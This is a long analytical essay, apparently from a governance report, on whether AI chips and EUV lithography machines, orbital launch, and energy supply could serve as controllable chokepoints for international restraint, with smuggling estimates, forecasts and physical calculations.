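Koopmanschap and Barten note that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They can't rule out that a determined government could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other, and what anyone would do after finding a violation.

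If governments tracked all new chips, the hidden stock could only shrink as chips broke down. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, about 35 percent would still work after ten years. At Barnett's lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, the number of chips a project needs falls by about as much in one year as the hidden stock would in ten.

Smuggling adds to the hidden stock, and smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave few formal records. Public estimates are very rough. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is less than 1 percent of the 20.2 million. But if all 140,000 chips were as fast as an H100, a developer with a quarter of them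 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three months.

Chipmaking machines are much easier to track than chips. In June 2026 ASML denied having shipped any EUV machine or specially designed parts to China, after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly raised concerns that the technology had reached the country. Liu reports that some people in the industry ridiculed the idea, because each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes, and needs extensive installation, calibration and servicing. Controllers who want an input that others can't smuggle should therefore control the machines rather than the chips, as long as they act before too many chips exist.

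### How long China would need

China has the strongest reason to develop alternatives to the controlled input and the most resources to do it. Forecasts of when it will succeed range from a few years to well over a decade, partly because forecasters define success differently.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China is 10 to 15 years behind |
| Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030 |
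| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s |
| The Chinese startup Langdao Silex, October 2026 | Its EUV light source on the market in three to five years |

Low and colleagues, in a joint forecast by the AI Futures Project and The Substrate, start from the history of ASML, the only company that has made commercial EUV machines. They count success as large-scale chip production, because a machine that prints a few working chips in a laboratory may still be many years from use in a factory. ASML had what could be called pre-commercial machines in 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. China reportedly had a prototype by December 2025, and adding the same thirteen years gives 2038. China might be faster because it can follow ASML's technical path with heavy state support,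 or slower because it starts with a weaker supplier network.

The faster progress reported in 2026 is real but limited to early steps. Langdao Silex says its prototype light source has 90 percent Chinese components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as 15 watts, whereas commercial machines use 250 or more. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, says he has yet to hear of a factory using another type of lithography machine, which China announced a few years ago, for mass production.

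China's EUV prototype has not yet made any chips, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, but Chinese work on DUV machines is further along. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) carries a Reuters report that a state-owned company in Shanghai, Aishengna, has started making them. It plans to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML produces 130 a year (James, 2026). Even at 20 a year, China would need nine years to make as many DUV machines as it imported between 2021 and 2024. The new machines also need further testing and remain far behind ASML's. If Chinese fabs use them for large-scale production before 2030, they will have done so several years earlier than Low and colleagues forecast.

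If a country needed ten years or more to build around the control, other governments would have plenty of time to respond. They would almost certainly notice the attempt, because a new lithography industry needs thousands of suppliers and years of cooperation with chipmakers. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that nobody will be able to build a secret fab for frontier AI chips in the coming years.

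But the control can fail long before China has its own EUV machines. If the computing power a project needs fell threefold every year for ten years, a project that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about two. Progress may well slow before then, but even a much smaller fall would let China run the project on chips it can already make. The time it takes to copy ASML's machines therefore protects a ban only if something also slows algorithmic progress.

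### Export controls and Chinese independence

The firmest control is on EUV machines. The United States persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of one to China in 2019, and export controls have kept them out since. In October 2022 the United States also barred Chinese buyers from the chips most useful for AI and from much of the equipment for making them, and it tightened these rules a year later. The chip rules have been less stable than the EUV controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a faster successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

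Dutch rules restrict some of the more advanced DUV machines, but Low and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still buy one older immersion model. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, so a complete ban would be expensive for the Dutch company. In April, members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban selling immersion DUV machines to Chinese chipmakers and servicing the machines. Withholding service may let controllers weaken machines they have already sold. China has its own controls at the other end of the supply chain, including on gallium.

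Critics argue that the American and Dutch controls have hastened Chinese independence. *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes the investor Frank Shi as saying that China finds its own solution every time America restricts exports. It also cites a technology journalist who thinks the controls may have backfired by giving China an urgent reason to develop its own tools. The timing gives this argument some support, since Chinese state-owned investors founded Aishengna, with seven billion yuan in registered capital, in August 2023, ten months after the American controls of 2022.

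Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted independence long before 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, made domestic chips a priority, and Aishengna took over engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which has worked on lithography since 2002. Chinese companies still buy all the foreign machines they can. Ahn suspects that China publicizes its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that restrictions are useless and should end, which would make little sense if China no longer wanted the imports.

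The controls have probably had both effects. They seem to have brought more money and urgency to an existing effort, while keeping better chips and machines out of China in the meantime. That may suit a government that wants to stay ahead for five years, but it could make a worldwide pause in the 2030s harder to agree on, because China would have little reason to trust the countries that withheld the machines.

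### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium in an appendix, and many writers on AI treaties have taken up the comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the main similarities. Both inputs have civilian and military uses, require large investments to produce, come from concentrated supply chains, and are easy to measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium because both depend on an input that is hard to make. It suggests that the United States and its allies could use their control over chips to support an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

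Chips are a better input to control than uranium in one respect, because they have to be manufactured and a single company makes the machines for the best ones. Uranium is present in rocks all over the world, and at least fourteen countries can enrich it.

| | Fissile material | Leading-edge chips |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful amount | Several kilograms for a bomb | No known minimum, and the need falls at least threefold a year |
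| What detectors can pick up | Radiation, at least from close by | Heat and power use, at large sites |
| After use | The explosion destroys it | The same chips can train another model |
| What the project produces | One weapon | A model that anyone who has a copy can copy again |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports two weaknesses that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips are harder to detect than fissile material because they are not radioactive, and the release of a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Somebody who stole a complete bomb design would still need fissile material for every bomb, but somebody who obtains a model's weights needs only a few chips to use them, because the training that required so much computing power is already done. A single violation could therefore spread a dangerous capability to many people who could not have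 trained the model themselves.

Governments also had far longer to develop nuclear controls than they may have for chips. The IAEA's first inspectors started work more than a decade after Hiroshima, and the agency gained the right to look beyond declared sites only in the 1990s, after Iraq's secret programme came to light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that comparable institutions for AI could also take "years or decades" to build. Governments had time to learn from Iraq because inspectors found its programme before it had produced a bomb, and because the amount of uranium Iraq needed did not fall in the meantime.

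## Launch to orbit

Settling space requires reaching orbit, and the only way to do that is on a rocket. Few organizations can build one big enough, and a launch is very easy to detect. The controlled input is a service, not a material, so controllers would have to refuse to carry the forbidden payload and stop anyone else from carrying it.

### What control of launch could hold back

Control of launch could postpone settlements beyond Earth, heavy industry in orbit or on asteroids, and probes to other stars. The probes would be the hardest to recall. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, points out that if settlers in one galaxy conquered another, their neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years. Punishment would come too late, so each probe would have to carry its own law enforcement.

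The essay proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI system able to overrule everyone in the colony. It would stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others, causing suffering on an enormous scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also prevent any new probe from leaving without a copy of itself. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

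The nightwatchmen's rules might last forever, so Forethought wants people to settle them after careful thought, even if that means delaying the probes. It also suggests waiting until technology is nearly mature and people know which dangers the rules must cover. It admits that bad rules could become permanent, that one bug could affect every colony, and that the colonists would live under extensive surveillance. These problems are good reasons to take time over the design, but until it is ready, something else has to stop the probes from launching.

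Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make it permanent by taking unowned resources in the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as falls on Earth, so whoever captured even a little of it could outgrow every rival without fighting. The essay suggests restricting the use of these resources, perhaps only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. New space treaties could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system.

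Such a clause might pass with little resistance, because few people who negotiate space treaties expect anyone to need it soon. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* likewise suggests that agreement may be most feasible on questions that are not yet urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system.

### One dominant company, twelve countries

In 2025 the American company SpaceX carried 2,225 of the 2,712 tonnes of spacecraft launched worldwide, or 82 percent, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. Every other provider carried less than 10 percent. SpaceX's share was 86 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q1 2026* (2026), and fell to 67 percent in the second, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026).

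Counts by country are less consistent. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, compiled by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, gives the United States 2,712 of 3,194 tonnes in 2025. Aviation Week, citing McDowell's annual review, reports 2,921 tons for the United States, 338 for China and 67 for Russia. Such tables may also credit a satellite to its owner's country instead of the country that launched it.

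| Share of payload mass | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 82% | 76% in the first half |
| United States | 85–88% | 85% so far |
| China | about 10% | 10% so far |
| Russia | about 2% | 3% so far |

American dominance of launch may grow. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted that the company's share of orbital payloads would be "maybe as high as 98%" in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Could Control Nearly All Orbital Payloads By 2027* (2025). Its share in the second quarter of 2026 was well below that. But a podcast summary from Forethought (2026) suggests that the United States could have around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's giant Starship rocket is in service.

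The national shares for 2026 score about 7,400 on the concentration index, equivalent to 1.4 equal suppliers. As with uranium, however, the share of current output is a poor guide to how many governments would have to refuse. OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026) counts twelve countries that have put an object into orbit themselves:

- Soviet Union, now Russia (1957)
- United States (1958)
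- France (1965)
- Japan (1970)
- China (1970)
- United Kingdom (1971)
- India (1980)
- Israel (1988)
- Iran (2009)
- North Korea (2012)
- New Zealand (2018)
- South Korea (2022)

Britain gave up its rocket in the year it reached orbit, which leaves eleven that can launch to orbit. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of breaking a ban, the chance that all eleven would keep it for 50 years is about 0.4 percent. Iran and North Korea are a particular problem because both reached orbit under heavy sanctions. Companies around the world have announced more than 30 small launchers in the past decade, although only a few have reached orbit.

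### Why reaching orbit takes a large machine

A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards, and it has to carry that mass with it. How much it needs follows from the rocket equation:

mass ratio = exp(velocity change / exhaust velocity)

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres per second. Gravity and air resistance during the climb add roughly another 1.6, so the rocket has to supply a total of 9.4. Burning kerosene with oxygen gives an exhaust velocity of about 3.4 kilometres per second. The mass ratio, which is the rocket's mass with full tanks divided by its mass with empty ones, must then be exp(9.4 / 3.4) = exp(2.76), or about 16. Fifteen-sixteenths of the rocket's launch mass has to be propellant, which leaves about 6 percent for the tanks, engines and payload.

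Engineers ease the problem by building rockets in stages and dropping the empty ones. If two stages each supply half the velocity, each needs a mass ratio of only 4, so it burns 75 percent of the mass it starts with. Suppose its structure takes another 8 percent. The remaining 17 percent is the load it carries, which for the first stage is the whole second stage. The payload is 17 percent of 17 percent, or about 3 percent of the mass at take-off. A 16-tonne payload therefore needs a rocket of more than 500 tonnes.

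| Journey | Velocity change | Mass ratio with kerosene | Mass ratio with liquid hydrogen (4.4 km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface to low orbit | 9.4 km/s | 16 | 8.5 |
| The Moon's surface to open space | 2.4 km/s | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Rest to 1 percent of the speed of light | 3,000 km/s | 10³⁸³ | 10²⁹⁶ |

The last row shows that no chemical rocket could send a fast probe to another star, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second and would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. A fast probe needs another kind of propulsion and far more energy than any spacecraft has today.

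The rocket equation is a law of physics, so the requirement for reaching orbit can't shrink every year as the requirement for chips does, but the payload can. In 2018 Japan put a 3-kilogram satellite into orbit with a rocket that weighed only 2.6 tonnes, less than many delivery trucks. Controllers might therefore be wrong to assume that a dangerous payload needs a huge rocket.

### Other ways up

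The Royal Society's *Space*, a report on the next 50 years, covers spaceplanes, SpinLaunch and space elevators as well as reusable rockets. None is likely to let an evader reach orbit unnoticed. A spaceplane might use air-breathing engines low in the atmosphere but would still need rockets above it. SpinLaunch, an American company, wants to spin a projectile in a vacuum chamber and release it at about 2 kilometres per second. A rocket would still have to supply the remaining 7 kilometres per second, at a mass ratio of about 8. A space elevator would need a cable more than 36,000 kilometres long, stronger than any material anyone can make in bulk. If built, it would be a far better chokepoint than rockets.

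The more serious substitute is the long-range missile, which already exists and is nearly a space launcher. Until 2019, Russia launched satellites on converted Soviet missiles built to carry nuclear warheads. A country with intercontinental missiles therefore has a stockpile of potential launchers, which it keeps ready, hides from its enemies and would be very reluctant to let inspectors count.

### Seeing the launch but not its purpose

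A rocket's power makes it hard to hide. The power in its exhaust is half its thrust multiplied by the exhaust velocity. For SpaceX's Falcon 9 at take-off, this is about 10 gigawatts, as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. Early-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect this kind of heat, to warn governments of incoming missiles within minutes. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes how such satellites sense a launch and report the missile's path. Radars and telescopes then track whatever reaches orbit. At the end of 2025 they had more than 32,000 objects on record, according to Aviation Week.

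None of this equipment can show what a payload is for. A craft on its way to an asteroid might be meant for research, mining or starting a self-sufficient industry. To find out, governments would need to inspect payloads on the ground, and no treaty gives them the right to do so. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for supervising its own companies, and under a later convention, states register objects after launch, with a brief description.

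Some proposals go further. In 1988 the Soviet Union suggested an international inspectorate, permanently stationed at launch sites, that would check payloads for weapons, but nobody set it up. Some of the necessary oversight does exist within countries. The EA Forum profile *Space governance* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration already licenses launches. Forethought suggests allowing missions beyond the solar system only if somebody verifies that they are scientific, which would also require inspection.

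Tracking the objects launched into orbit would be manageable. The OECD counts 329 launches in 2025, carrying about 4,900 objects, most of them nearly identical communications satellites. That is about 13 objects a day worldwide, whereas a chip treaty would have to track millions of chips.

Inspectors would have difficulty knowing what to look for. They could recognize a bomb, but a robot that can repair mining machines might also be able to build them. Its owner could make it much more capable after launch by sending it new software by radio, so inspectors would have to judge what the hardware could do with the best software anyone might write later. A ban on sending any manufacturing equipment into space would be much easier to check, but it would also forbid a lot of harmless work.

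### India's cryogenic engine

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to restrict exports of rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It covers space launchers and their main parts because they can also be used for missiles. Each member decides on its own exports, and nobody can punish a member for a sale.

India had reached orbit in 1980 with a small rocket, but it wanted to launch heavy communications satellites to geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up. That required an upper stage burning liquid hydrogen, whose higher exhaust velocity greatly reduces the mass of propellant needed. Such engines are called cryogenic because hydrogen is liquid only below about −253 °C. The pumps must move this liquid within metres of a very hot flame, and few countries had mastered the technique.

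In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organization signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for cryogenic engines and the knowledge to make them. The United States objected that the sale broke the regime's rules, although neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to it. India replied that a cryogenic engine is a poor choice for a missile, because the fuel takes a long time to load and quickly boils away. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both agencies. Russia wanted to launch American satellites and join the space station, so in July 1993 it agreed to sell India only seven finished engines and withhold the knowledge to build them.

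India started its own engine project in 1994, drawing on research from the previous decade. That year the police arrested Nambi Narayanan, one of its leading engineers, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. The Russian engines flew on India's new rocket from 2001. The first flight with an Indian engine failed in April 2010 when a fuel pump stopped, and the second succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia had withdrawn its help.

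India's engine was delayed by two decades, which is a long time for one component. Some of the delay had other causes, including the arrest and perhaps the seven Russian engines, which made an Indian one less urgent. The case is often described as a failure of export control, since India got its engine in the end and by 2023 was using a larger one to send a lander to the Moon. India could also reach space throughout the delay, because it had another rocket for lighter satellites and paid the European company Arianespace to launch many of the heavy ones. To hold back a country in India's position, controllers would have had to withhold launch services as well as engines.

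South Korea is the newest country on the OECD's list. Its first successful launcher, in 2013, used a first stage that Russia supplied complete, without sharing the technology. South Korea began developing an all-Korean rocket, Nuri, in 2010. Nuri failed on its first flight in 2021 and reached orbit in June 2022, twelve years after the project started. SpaceX reached orbit only six years after its founding in 2002, but it could hire experienced American engineers and buy from American suppliers.

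### Stopping a rocket that already exists

A newcomer would need six to twenty years to develop its own rockets, which would give other governments ample time to respond. A country that already has rockets can break the ban in the roughly nine minutes a rocket takes to reach orbit, so the controllers can enforce it only if they find and stop the preparations first or can shoot the rocket down.

The United States plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of its Golden Dome missile defence, and these could in principle also attack space launches. According to Scientific American, the constellation this would require does not yet exist. A Forethought podcast discusses whether the United States could use such weapons and its lead in launch to lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming and hacking the interceptors, blinding them with lasers or striking American launch sites.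 Enforcing a launch ban this way could easily start a war between nuclear powers.

Another idea is to block the way up with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates how well that would work. The expected number of fatal collisions is the rate at which dangerous fragments cross each square metre, multiplied by the rocket's area and the time it spends among them:

10⁻¹¹ per m² per second × 100 m² × 500 seconds = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

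or one lost rocket in two million launches. Even if a runaway chain of collisions made this 500,000 times worse, the expected number would be only 0.25 per launch. About 78 percent of rockets would get through, and the cost of each success would rise by 28 percent. Closing the route to unshielded rockets might take a million tons of debris in the most harmful sizes and orbits, or about 370 years of launches at the 2025 rate. The debris would also destroy the satellites that controllers need in order to see launches.

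The note adds that space has no "Gibraltar-style" chokepoint, because a rocket can leave from almost anywhere and in many directions. The places to control are therefore the launch sites and the factories that make large engines.

### A single probe could be enough

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how a civilization might spread to other galaxies in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). Robots would dismantle Mercury over about three decades and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would power launchers that fire probes at a large fraction of the speed of light. About six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy within reach. On arrival, each probe would copy itself from local material, and the copies would settle the rest of the galaxy.

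Nobody would have to launch those probes from Earth. A rocket would only need to carry the first machines that can mine, build collectors and make more machines. In 1980 a NASA study sketched such a "seed" factory for the Moon, with a mass of about 100 tonnes and the ability to copy itself in a year. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, so the number of doublings needed to match it is

log₂(3.3 × 10²³ / 10⁵) ≈ 62.

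That would take 62 years at one doubling a year, or about five years at one a month, though growth would probably slow as the machines ran short of rare elements or couldn't shed heat fast enough. Sending ten seeds instead of one would save a violator only about three doublings. Almost all the harm therefore comes from the first successful launch, so controllers have to prevent every launch, whereas a ban on an activity that needs thousands of chips can still work if a few chips are diverted.

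If a craft gets past the launch controls, its long travel time gives the controllers a second chance to stop it. A craft needs about three days to reach the Moon and months or years to reach most asteroids, and radar can track it for at least the first part of the trip. If other governments know what it carries, they may be able to catch it or destroy what it builds before that has doubled many times, so a leak is most dangerous when nobody recognizes it. They could also overtake a slow probe headed for another star at any time in the next few thousand years.

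### Industry that no longer needs Earth

Control of launch works because leaving Earth is difficult. A rocket leaving the Moon needs a mass ratio of only 2, and a machine on a small asteroid could almost throw its cargo into space. These launches would not need a giant first stage that inspectors could find, and today's warning satellites monitor the Earth. Once a factory off Earth can make its own spacecraft and replacement parts, it can keep expanding even if every launch site on Earth is closed.

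Such an industry could grow out of activities that nobody wanted to forbid, such as repairing satellites or making rocket fuel from lunar ice. To keep their power, controllers would have to stop this development well before it was complete. They might ban the manufacture of engines, computers or robots anywhere but on Earth, so that building even the first such factory in space would already break the rules. Acting early matters even more if one government gets there first. Forethought is somewhat worried that an actor with a self-sustaining presence in space might spread debris to delay everyone else.

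Large data centres in orbit would come earlier and threaten launch control less. Leicht, in *Escape Velocity*, argues that much of the computing capacity built in the 2030s could be in space, where governments could not send in troops or shut down the power stations. That would weaken any control of chips that relies on visiting them. But operators would still need rockets from Earth to deliver every new or replacement chip. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* says the business case depends on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less. The OECD describes the technology as largely unproven at scale, even though companies have filed plans for up to a million satellites.

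Self-sufficient industry in space looks much further off. In more than two years on Mars, a NASA experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's air. The largest asteroid sample ever returned to Earth weighs about the same. No machine has ever built a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Forethought's researchers take the prospect more seriously than most people in the space industry do because they expect AI to speed up engineering and robotics enormously. If it does, the past pace of space exploration would be a poor guide to future progress.

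Even then, the last steps to self-sufficiency may be slow. The engineers who developed the NASA seed factory concept expected it to make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts and import the rest, such as computer chips, from Earth. The most advanced chips would be especially hard to make elsewhere because the machines that print them need so many suppliers. A colony could manage with cruder chips, as China's chipmakers do with older machines, but it would still need a working chip industry. Until it had one, controllers on Earth could stop its growth by refusing to send the parts it couldn't make.

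## Energy

Nobody can enforce restraint by withholding energy, because it comes from too many places and in too many forms. Energy is still useful to controllers because every large physical project needs it, including AI training, rocket factories and enrichment plants, and heavy use is hard to hide.

The projects that matter also need little energy. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 32,000 H100s about three months. If each chip and its cooling draw a kilowatt, the run uses 70 gigawatt-hours, which the United States generates in about eight minutes. At seven cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $5 million, while the chips cost close to $1 billion. A Falcon 9 burns about 155 tonnes of kerosene on its way to orbit, less than an Airbus A380 carries with full tanks. A small centrifuge plant can run on one diesel generator.

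### A supply that nobody can corner

Every country generates electricity and most of it never crosses a border, so foreigners have little to withhold. Akimitsu gives electricity no score on the concentration index because waiting times, not a dominant seller, limit new American data centres. A typical new generator waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from under two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years. A government can let a favoured project jump that queue. Private developers already avoid it by putting power plants next to their data centres, according to *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026).

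A state can also divert electricity to a project from other customers. A site drawing 1 gigawatt around the clock would use 0.2 percent of what the United States generated in 2025. As in Olson's wartime cases, controllers would have to deprive the whole country of electricity to deprive the project of it, and the government would probably cut off the project last.

### Gas turbines

The supply of some energy equipment is much more concentrated than the supply of energy itself. Three companies have taken about 90 percent of orders for heavy-duty gas turbines since 2015, according to Argus Media. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index must therefore be at least 3 × 30² = 2,700, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

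| Maker | Country | Orders waiting in mid-2026 | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | United States | 116 GW, including reserved slots | From 20 to 30 GW a year by 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | Germany | 69 GW | 15–16 GW in 2026, with more capacity planned |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Japan | 35 GW | Twice its 2024 capacity |

GE Vernova is now booking gas turbine deliveries for 2031, and Siemens Energy's customers wait about three years (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). Siemens Energy thinks demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

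The market looks less concentrated when smaller turbines are included. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* lists 26 manufacturers with 44 assembly plants, and gives the big three about 66 percent of capacity. Its figures imply global capacity of about 67 gigawatts a year. If the big three all refused to sell, the others could still make about 23 gigawatts a year, enough for about twenty large data centres.

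High demand is already drawing in other suppliers. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility is more than doubling its capacity, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia is selling in the United States again (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Analysts disagree about how fast the shortage will ease. BloombergNEF expects world capacity to grow by more than half by 2030, while Luckow expects growth of roughly 30 percent.

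A better chokepoint may be further up the supply chain, in the turbine blades. The hottest blades in a large turbine are single crystals of metal, which keep their strength at temperatures that would deform ordinary castings. BloombergNEF counts these blades among the parts that now limit turbine deliveries. But a turbine with simpler blades still works, though it runs at lower temperatures and uses more fuel.

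A state can sometimes evade a refusal to sell, as Russia did in Crimea. After Russia seized the peninsula in 2014, the European Union banned sales of power equipment there. In 2017 Siemens discovered that four turbines it had sold for a power station in southern Russia were in Crimea. Each weighed nearly 200 tonnes, about as much as one of ASML's EUV machines, but Russia could move them over territory it controlled and install them without Siemens's help.

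### Transformers

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and almost every large site needs at least one to connect to the grid. Dvorkin (2026), an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, notes that planners often assume such equipment will be available. He and Boyu Yao estimate that if demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* that a trade disruption would raise the shortfall to about 25 percent.

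Reported waiting times vary a great deal:

- 12 to 14 months from approval of the drawings, according to Patrick Tarver, an American broker quoted in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*
- 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for those that connect power stations to the grid, in an American survey from mid-2025 that POWER Magazine also cites
- up to four years for high-capacity units, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026)
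- up to four years for large power transformers, in an industry survey by the IEA, the International Energy Agency

Tarver sells transformers, so he has an interest in saying there is no shortage. But he may be right that utilities overlook quicker suppliers because they buy only from approved makers. If so, an evader without such rules might wait less time for transformers than an ordinary utility.

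China is in the best position to withhold transformers. It has about 60 percent of the world's production capacity, according to an IEA figure cited in *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026). Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm, estimated that imports would supply 80 percent of American power transformers in 2025. Only one American mill makes the special steel for their cores.

Other countries could replace Chinese transformers fairly quickly. Siemens Energy is building a transformer plant in North Carolina for $150 million, a small fraction of what a leading-edge chip factory costs, and expects to start production in early 2027. A determined government could also reuse transformers already in service elsewhere, since they last for decades and every grid has many of them. Turbines and transformers are both better chokepoints than energy, but withholding them would mostly cause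 a delay of one to five years.

### Replacing one source with another

A developer who can't get a large turbine can use several small ones, or do without gas. Luckow finds that developers are choosing simpler gas plants because they are quicker to build. Reuters' *US-Driven Gas Turbine Crunch May Speed Global Clean Power Uptake* (2026) suggests that the shortage may push other countries toward cleaner sources.

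| Source | Usual construction time | What else can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm with batteries | 1–2 years | Land, transformers and a grid connection |
| Simple gas plant | 1–2 years | About 3–5 years for a large turbine |
| Gas plant that also uses its exhaust heat | 2–3 years | The same |
| Nuclear reactor | 5–6 years in China, 10–18 for recent American and European ones | Licensing and finance |

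Solar power can now supply a large site day and night. In January 2025 Masdar, a state-owned company in Abu Dhabi, announced a project to deliver 1 gigawatt continuously from 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and planned to have it running in 2027. If others can build as fast, a builder cut off from gas and uranium could replace a gigawatt of supply in two or three years.

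These alternatives also have concentrated supply chains. China has by far the largest share of manufacturing for batteries and renewable power equipment, according to the IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks*. Akimitsu argues that a country moving from fossil fuels to solar and wind becomes dependent on refined minerals instead. To stop new supply, China would have to withhold panels and batteries while the United States, Germany and Japan withheld turbines, and every existing power station would still keep running.

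A given amount of computing also needs less energy every year. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient annually. Physics sets a minimum, but today's chips use far more than that. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An H100 at full speed, with its cooling, uses about 10⁻¹² joules per operation. If each operation had to erase a thousand bits, the energy could still fall by a factor of about 330,000, which would take 38 years at the present rate.

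### The heat from a gigawatt

The owner of a data centre that draws 1 gigawatt has to remove heat at the same rate. For air or water that only warms up, the amount needed is

mass per second = power / (specific heat × rise in temperature).

Water has a specific heat of about 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. Carrying away 1 gigawatt of heat by warming water 10 °C therefore takes 10⁹ / (4,200 × 10), or about 24,000 kilograms of water per second. Evaporation takes much less water because each kilogram that evaporates carries off about 2.4 million joules.

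| Way to remove 1 gigawatt | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Warming air by 10 °C | 100 tonnes a second |
| Warming river water by 10 °C | 24 tonnes a second, over a third of the Thames's average flow above London |
| Evaporating water | 0.42 tonnes a second, or 36,000 tonnes a day |

All three methods need large outdoor equipment, such as long rows of fans, cooling towers or large pipes to a river. Spread over a square kilometre, the heat amounts to 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as the midday sun delivers. The American Landsat satellites take thermal images with pixels about 100 metres wide, so a site that size would cover about a hundred pixels. Evaporation makes the site look cooler in these images but can produce clouds of vapour.

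Generating the power on site adds heat. A simple gas turbine turns about 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a plant supplying 1 gigawatt of electricity also gives off 1.5 gigawatts of heat, much of it as exhaust at around 500 °C. Solar panels produce no exhaust, but the Abu Dhabi solar project covers roughly 90 square kilometres.

Data centres below 10 megawatts, the limit of satellite detection, are hard to distinguish from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 1-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 megawatts, about 100 H100s and their cooling fit into a 12-metre container, with the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

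### Activities exposed by their energy use

American intelligence studied the Soviet bomb programme by estimating its electricity use. In 1958 an engineer from the power company Boston Edison noticed a photograph in a Soviet magazine of a control room for the Urals grid. Analysts matched the diagram on the control room's wall with other reports to estimate how much power was going to secret nuclear plants, including one that enriched uranium by gas diffusion.

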